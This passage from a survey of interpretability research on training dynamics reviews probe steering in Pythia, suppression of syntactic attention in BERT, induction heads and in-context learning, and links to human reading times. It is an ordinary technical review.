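Another way to test whether a model uses a feature is to push the model's vectors along the direction that a probe reads. *Lagged Coupling* (Xun, 2026) did this for six sizes of Pythia at eight checkpoints each. By step 1,000, a probe could distinguish the two possible answers to simple questions almost perfectly in every model. Xun then added a step of length 1 along the probe's direction and compared the change in the model's answers with the effect of random directions. In 43 of the 48 combinations of model and checkpoint, the effect was within two standard deviations of the random ones. In four of the other five, all from the first 2,000 steps, the effect was harmful.

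Xun concludes that information becomes readable before it affects the output. The best evidence is the models' own answers. In the largest model, the answer score ranked a random positive example above a random negative one 52 per cent of the time at first and 91 per cent at the end, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The model therefore had readable information at step 1,000 that it hardly used in its answers.

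The steering results are weaker evidence. By the end of training, the largest model must have been using some information about the answer, yet steering had no clear effect. Probably the model used a different direction from the probe's, or the push was too small. The relative size of the same push also changed between checkpoints. In the largest model, the typical size of the vectors along this direction grew from 0.038 to 2.16, so a push of length 1 was 26 times the typical size early on and less than half of it at the end. But Xun tried several strengths and got similar results. A repeat on two sizes of OLMo-2, another family of language models, found effects in the same direction, but smaller.

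### Which orderings recur

For the German neuron, the MSGS models and Xun's largest Pythia model, the feature was present in the network's vectors before the network relied on it. To some extent this order is inevitable, because a network cannot rely on information that its vectors do not carry. The length of the delay is more informative, and it varies a great deal. The German neuron's effect was still growing dozens of checkpoints after it could detect German reliably. In the networks that LaBonte and Muthukumar analysed, the shortcut controlled the predictions almost as soon as it had grown.

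Networks also tend to learn simple features before complex ones, as seen in artificial data, in images and in the shift from token detectors to grammatical ones. But it is hard to tell in advance which features will be simple for a network. Without any disagreeing sentences, most of the RoBERTa models in MSGS preferred grammar to sentence length, even though length seems an obvious surface cue, but they strongly preferred capitalisation to grammar. Calling a feature simple because a network learned it first would make the rule true by definition. Qiu and colleagues avoid this by fixing the complexity of each feature beforehand.

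Whether early features later fade depends on the data and on what the researcher measures. Strong shortcuts persisted in the Boolean networks and weak ones faded, while most of Pythia's early German neurons lost their function within a few checkpoints. The choice of checkpoints also affects the result. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) fitted a crosscoder to the output layer of a Pythia model, and 24.1 per cent of its detectors peaked early and then decayed. In a new crosscoder fitted without the checkpoints before step 256, only 0.02 per cent did. The original detectors' curves still showed the decay from step 256 onwards, so the early checkpoints were necessary for finding these detectors. The same kind of analysis found few early-decaying detectors in an OLMo-2 model, but its earliest available checkpoint was from step 150, so the difference between the two models may come from which checkpoints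 their developers saved.

Checkpoint labels need checking. Xun compared the contents of the public Pythia files and found that, in one version of the 2.8-billion-parameter model, files labelled as different training steps contained identical parameters. Any measure of reliance would have appeared unchanged between those steps.

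## Whether a new attention pattern causes a new ability

Checkpoints can show that an attention pattern forms just before a model gains an ability, but this order does not show that the pattern causes the ability. Something else may have caused both, or the pattern may be a by-product that does not contribute to the ability. Many things change early in training, so coincidences are likely. Attention sinks, for example, also form within a short stretch of steps.

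To find out whether a model needs an attention pattern to develop an ability, researchers have to intervene during training. They can block the pattern and check whether the ability still appears, or change when the pattern forms and check whether the ability appears at a different time. Removing the pattern from the finished model shows only whether that model depends on it now. Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023), in *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, point out that a pattern could lose its function during training, like the human tailbone, yet become so entangled with the rest of the network that removing it still does damage.

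### Syntactic attention in BERT

Chen and colleagues studied BERT heads that attend to grammatically related words. In a dependency parse, every word except the main one has a parent, which is the word it modifies or completes. In *birds build ugly nests*, the parent of *ugly* is *nests*, and the parent of both *birds* and *nests* is *build*. Some heads specialise in one such relation, such as the one between a verb and its object. Chen and colleagues call this specialisation syntactic attention structure.

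To score it, they treat each head as a guesser. The head's guess for the parent of word i is the word j with the largest value of

max(α_ij, α_ji)

which is the larger of the attention weights from i to j and from j to i. For each grammatical relation, they keep the head whose guesses best match parsed newspaper sentences. The unlabelled attachment score is the share of words whose parent these heads guess correctly. If they are right about *ugly* and *nests* but wrong about *birds*, the score is 67 per cent. The score shows only where heads attend, and a head that always attended to the next word would also do well on adjectives, because English adjectives usually come just before their nouns.

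A separate test, BLiMP, measures grammatical ability with 67 sets of 1,000 sentence pairs. One pair is *These patients do respect themselves* and *These patients do respect himself*. BERT is correct if it gives the acceptable sentence the higher probability score, so guessing would be right half the time.

In three training runs from different starting values, BERT's loss fell steeply between about steps 20,000 and 30,000. The attachment score rose sharply at the start of this drop, then levelled off. BLiMP accuracy began to rise sharply later, while the loss was still falling. The learning rate had finished its initial increase by step 10,000, so the training schedule does not explain the timing.

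However, Chen and colleagues found no significant correlation between the attachment score and BLiMP accuracy across 25 fully trained BERT models. This does not rule out a causal link, because the pattern may only need to reach a minimum level that all 25 models exceeded.

### Suppressing and promoting the pattern

To intervene, Chen and colleagues added a term to the training loss:

L = L_words + λ Σ (max α_ij + max α_ji)

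L_words is BERT's usual loss for predicting hidden words. The sum runs over all pairs of parent and dependent, and each maximum is the largest weight in any head of any layer. A positive λ penalises attention between grammatically related words, and a negative λ rewards it. The table gives averages over three runs, with the usual loss only:

| Training | Loss, step 100,000 | Loss, step 300,000 | BLiMP, step 100,000 (%) | BLiMP, step 300,000 (%) |
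|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.77 | 1.55 | 74 | 75 |
| Pattern promoted throughout | 2.39 | 2.17 | 74 | 77 |
| Pattern suppressed throughout | 2.02 | 1.76 | 67 | 62 |
| Pattern suppressed for 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 1.55 | 75 | 76 |

Permanently suppressing the attention pattern prevented the sudden rise in BLiMP accuracy. The final gap of 13 points between the ordinary and suppressed models is imprecise, since each had a standard error of 5 points at step 300,000. But when Chen and colleagues made the pattern start at other points in training, the rise in grammatical ability still came after it. This would be unlikely if the original timing were a coincidence, so it is their best evidence that grammatical ability depends on the pattern or on something closely tied to it.

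Other results suggest that the pattern competes with a different way of predicting words. When Chen and colleagues trained models with the pattern suppressed, the loss began to drop sharply at around step 6,000, much earlier than usual. For a while, these models did better than both ordinary models and those in which the pattern was promoted. The suppressed models seem to have learned to use distant context first. Their predictions improved earliest when they received long stretches of text, and they put less attention on nearby words than ordinary BERT did.

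The two conclusions are compatible because BLiMP tests only grammar, whereas the loss depends on everything that helps to predict a word. A model can need syntactic attention for grammar and still predict words worse if that attention takes the place of something else. Promoting the pattern throughout training had roughly this effect, raising the loss by 0.62 at both steps while leaving BLiMP accuracy about the same. Some of this increase may come directly from the reward, which encourages the network to attend to related words even when that doesn't help.

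Brief suppression avoids that problem because the penalty ends long before the final measurement. After 3,000 steps of suppression, the pattern appeared sooner and more strongly than usual, and the loss at step 100,000 was slightly lower. By step 300,000 the gain had disappeared, so the evidence for competition is more about how fast the model learns than how good the finished model is.

Longer suppression had lasting effects. If Chen and colleagues lifted the penalty after the early drop in loss had ended, the sudden rise in syntactic attention never occurred. If they lifted it in the middle of that drop, the models were worst on every measure, including BLiMP. The models whose penalty was lifted after the drop suffered only limited damage, although they had also missed the rise in syntactic attention. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that models strictly need the pattern, and it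 suggests that changing the training objective can itself do harm if the timing is bad.

### Induction heads and learning from context

A second pattern comes from induction heads, which appear in models that generate text from left to right. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token, attends to the token that followed it, and makes that token more likely to come next. After *Mrs Dursley ... Mrs*, it raises the probability of *Dursley*. The usual version needs two layers. At each position, a head in an earlier layer stores the previous token, and the induction head searches these records for the current token.

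Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, proposed that induction heads account for most in-context learning, meaning a model's ability to use earlier text to improve its predictions. They measured this ability as the loss on the 50th token minus the loss on the 500th. In models with at least two layers, this difference rose from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, then stayed level. Induction heads formed in the same period. One-layer models formed no induction heads and showed no such rise.

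Olsson and colleagues acknowledged that both changes could have a common cause. Perhaps the models were learning at that point to combine heads from different layers, which would make induction heads possible along with many other mechanisms. To go beyond timing, they changed the transformer so that each head could mix the key of the current token with the key of the one before:

k_j(new) = σ(a)·k_j + (1 − σ(a))·k_(j−1)

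where training sets a separately for each head. A single layer can then form induction heads, because the key at each position already carries information about the preceding token. One-layer models now did acquire in-context learning, and deeper models acquired it earlier. The change makes any use of the preceding token easier, though, not just induction.

The researchers also removed heads from trained models. In small models with only attention layers, they found that almost all in-context learning came from induction heads. They had no such results for their large models. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that removing heads after training does not show that their formation caused the ability.

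### Copying and other learning from context

Later experiments support the causal claim for tasks that consist of finding and repeating earlier material. In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and Hill (2024) held chosen activations fixed throughout training on artificial data and identified three interacting parts whose development leads to the induction head and the sudden fall in loss. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) reduces a small transformer to 19 quantities, three of which together make up an induction head. When training could change only those three, the head emerged slightly sooner than usual. In *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025), removing all induction heads from models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters reduced their predictions of artificial sequences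 to chance, while removing the same number of other heads had little effect.

The evidence for the broader claim is weaker, partly because "in-context learning" has two meanings. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, studied the more common one, solving a new case of a task after seeing a few worked examples. They compared induction heads with function-vector heads, whose output represents the task itself. Inserting such a head's average output for a task into a prompt with scrambled answers helps the model answer correctly. In models with over a billion parameters, removing induction heads while sparing the top function-vector heads lowered accuracy about as little as removing random heads did. Removing function-vector heads lowered it much more. Olsson and colleagues instead measured in-context learning as a difference in loss, and induction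 heads generally mattered more for that measure.

Many function-vector heads in Pythia models behaved like induction heads earlier in training, and none changed in the other direction. Yin and Steinhardt suggest that induction heads may be a stepping stone to function-vector heads. This is again an inference from the order of the changes, and they proposed testing it by removing induction heads during training.

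Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, ran a related test by removing the reward for copying. They trained a model with a billion parameters on ordinary text but left a token out of the loss if it and the token before it had already occurred together in the same text. This excluded 31.7 per cent of tokens. Only one of the model's 128 heads ever attended strongly in the induction pattern, compared with 12 in an ordinary model. They then tested both models on 34 tasks that require new answers, such as naming a country's capital after five examples with other countries. All figures are percentages of correct answers:

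| Test | Ordinary training | Copying left out of the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating random tokens (step 5,000) | 93.7 | 13.3 |
| 34 tasks, usual examples | 20.6 | 19.5 |
| 34 tasks, correct answer never among the examples | 15.1 | 22.1 |
| Sentiment only, usual examples | 64.6 | 17.4 |
| Sentiment only, correct answer never among the examples | 2.7 | 36.8 |

The ability to learn new tasks from examples appeared at about the same time in both models, although the second did not show the usual sudden change. A control model trained with the same number of tokens left out at random still repeated random tokens 93.5 per cent of the time at step 5,000, so having less to learn from did not cause the loss of copying. These results are strong evidence against the idea that a burst of induction heads has to come first, although the main comparison used one run of each kind and accuracy was low on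 many tasks.

The second model's higher score of 22.1 per cent doesn't show that it was better at learning tasks. Continuing an earlier pair was always wrong for the tokens that remained in its loss, so it learned to avoid repetition. Avoiding repetition helps when the correct answer is never among the examples and hurts when it usually is, which would explain the reversal on sentiment.

### Both patterns and human reading

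Aoyama and Wilcox (2025), in *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition*, suppressed both patterns to study a different outcome, how well a language model's probabilities predict human reading times. People tend to read a word more slowly if it is improbable in its context. Early in training, the model's probabilities become better at predicting reading times, but later they often become worse, even as the model's loss keeps falling. Aoyama and Wilcox measured this predictive power as the gain in fit from adding the language model's −log P for each word to a statistical model of reading times based on word length and frequency.

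In three of four sets of reading data, the models' fit to the data peaked at about the time syntactic attention and induction heads emerged. To find which heads were responsible, the researchers first removed them one at a time. They calculated 200 correlations between how strongly heads showed a pattern and how much removing them improved the fit. None remained significant after correction for the number of tests, and the typical direction of the correlations differed between GPT-2 and Pythia models.

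They then trained two-layer GPT-2 models on 10 billion tokens with a penalty on one pattern or the other. The syntactic penalty was slightly adapted from the BERT study. It pushed the attachment score close to zero, and a stronger penalty gave lower BLiMP accuracy, which extends the BERT result to a second type of model. The syntactic penalty also generally improved the final fit to human reading. The copying penalty had mixed effects and made the fit worse on one dataset at both strengths tried. In many cases, the penalties reduced the late decline without stopping it.

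Aoyama and Wilcox conclude that the transition changes what the model learns afterwards, because they could not trace the decline to particular heads. Another possible explanation is that the penalty slows learning. If the fit first rises and then falls, a model that learns more slowly would remain closer to its peak. Comparing models with and without the penalty at equal loss would help distinguish these explanations. Induction heads cannot be the only cause of the decline, because it also occurred in one-layer models, which cannot form them.

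### Substitutes and side effects

A penalty on an attention pattern may fail to remove the ability it targets. Şahin and colleagues tried penalising the induction pattern directly before they settled on changing which tokens counted. When they calculated the penalty on random repeated sequences, the models still used the pattern and copied in ordinary text. Aoyama and Wilcox also used random sequences for their copying penalty. Their models became worse at using context, but some copying may have survived and contributed to the mixed results.

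When Şahin and colleagues calculated the penalty on the training text itself, the pattern weakened everywhere, but the models could still repeat random sequences because they had learned to get the information from one token away from the usual position. Resetting induction heads to random values whenever they formed did not work either, and a small model ended up with three times as many of them as usual. As long as the text contains repetition, copying lowers the loss, so training produces some way to copy.

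The penalty on syntactic attention also discourages attention to neighbouring words in general, because grammatically related words are often next to each other. The drop in BLiMP accuracy could come partly from the loss of other local information. Chen and colleagues accept that the real cause may be something closely associated with the pattern. A useful control would be to penalise attention between an equal number of neighbouring but grammatically unrelated words, similar to leaving out random tokens in the copying experiment.

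Suppressing syntactic attention throughout training produces a different model, so it has the same limitation as the retraining tests that Fisher and colleagues call algorithm reliance. BERT trained this way still chose the acceptable sentence in 62 to 67 per cent of pairs, so it learned some grammar by other means. Ordinary BERT may use syntactic attention for those sentences, and only an intervention on that model can test this.
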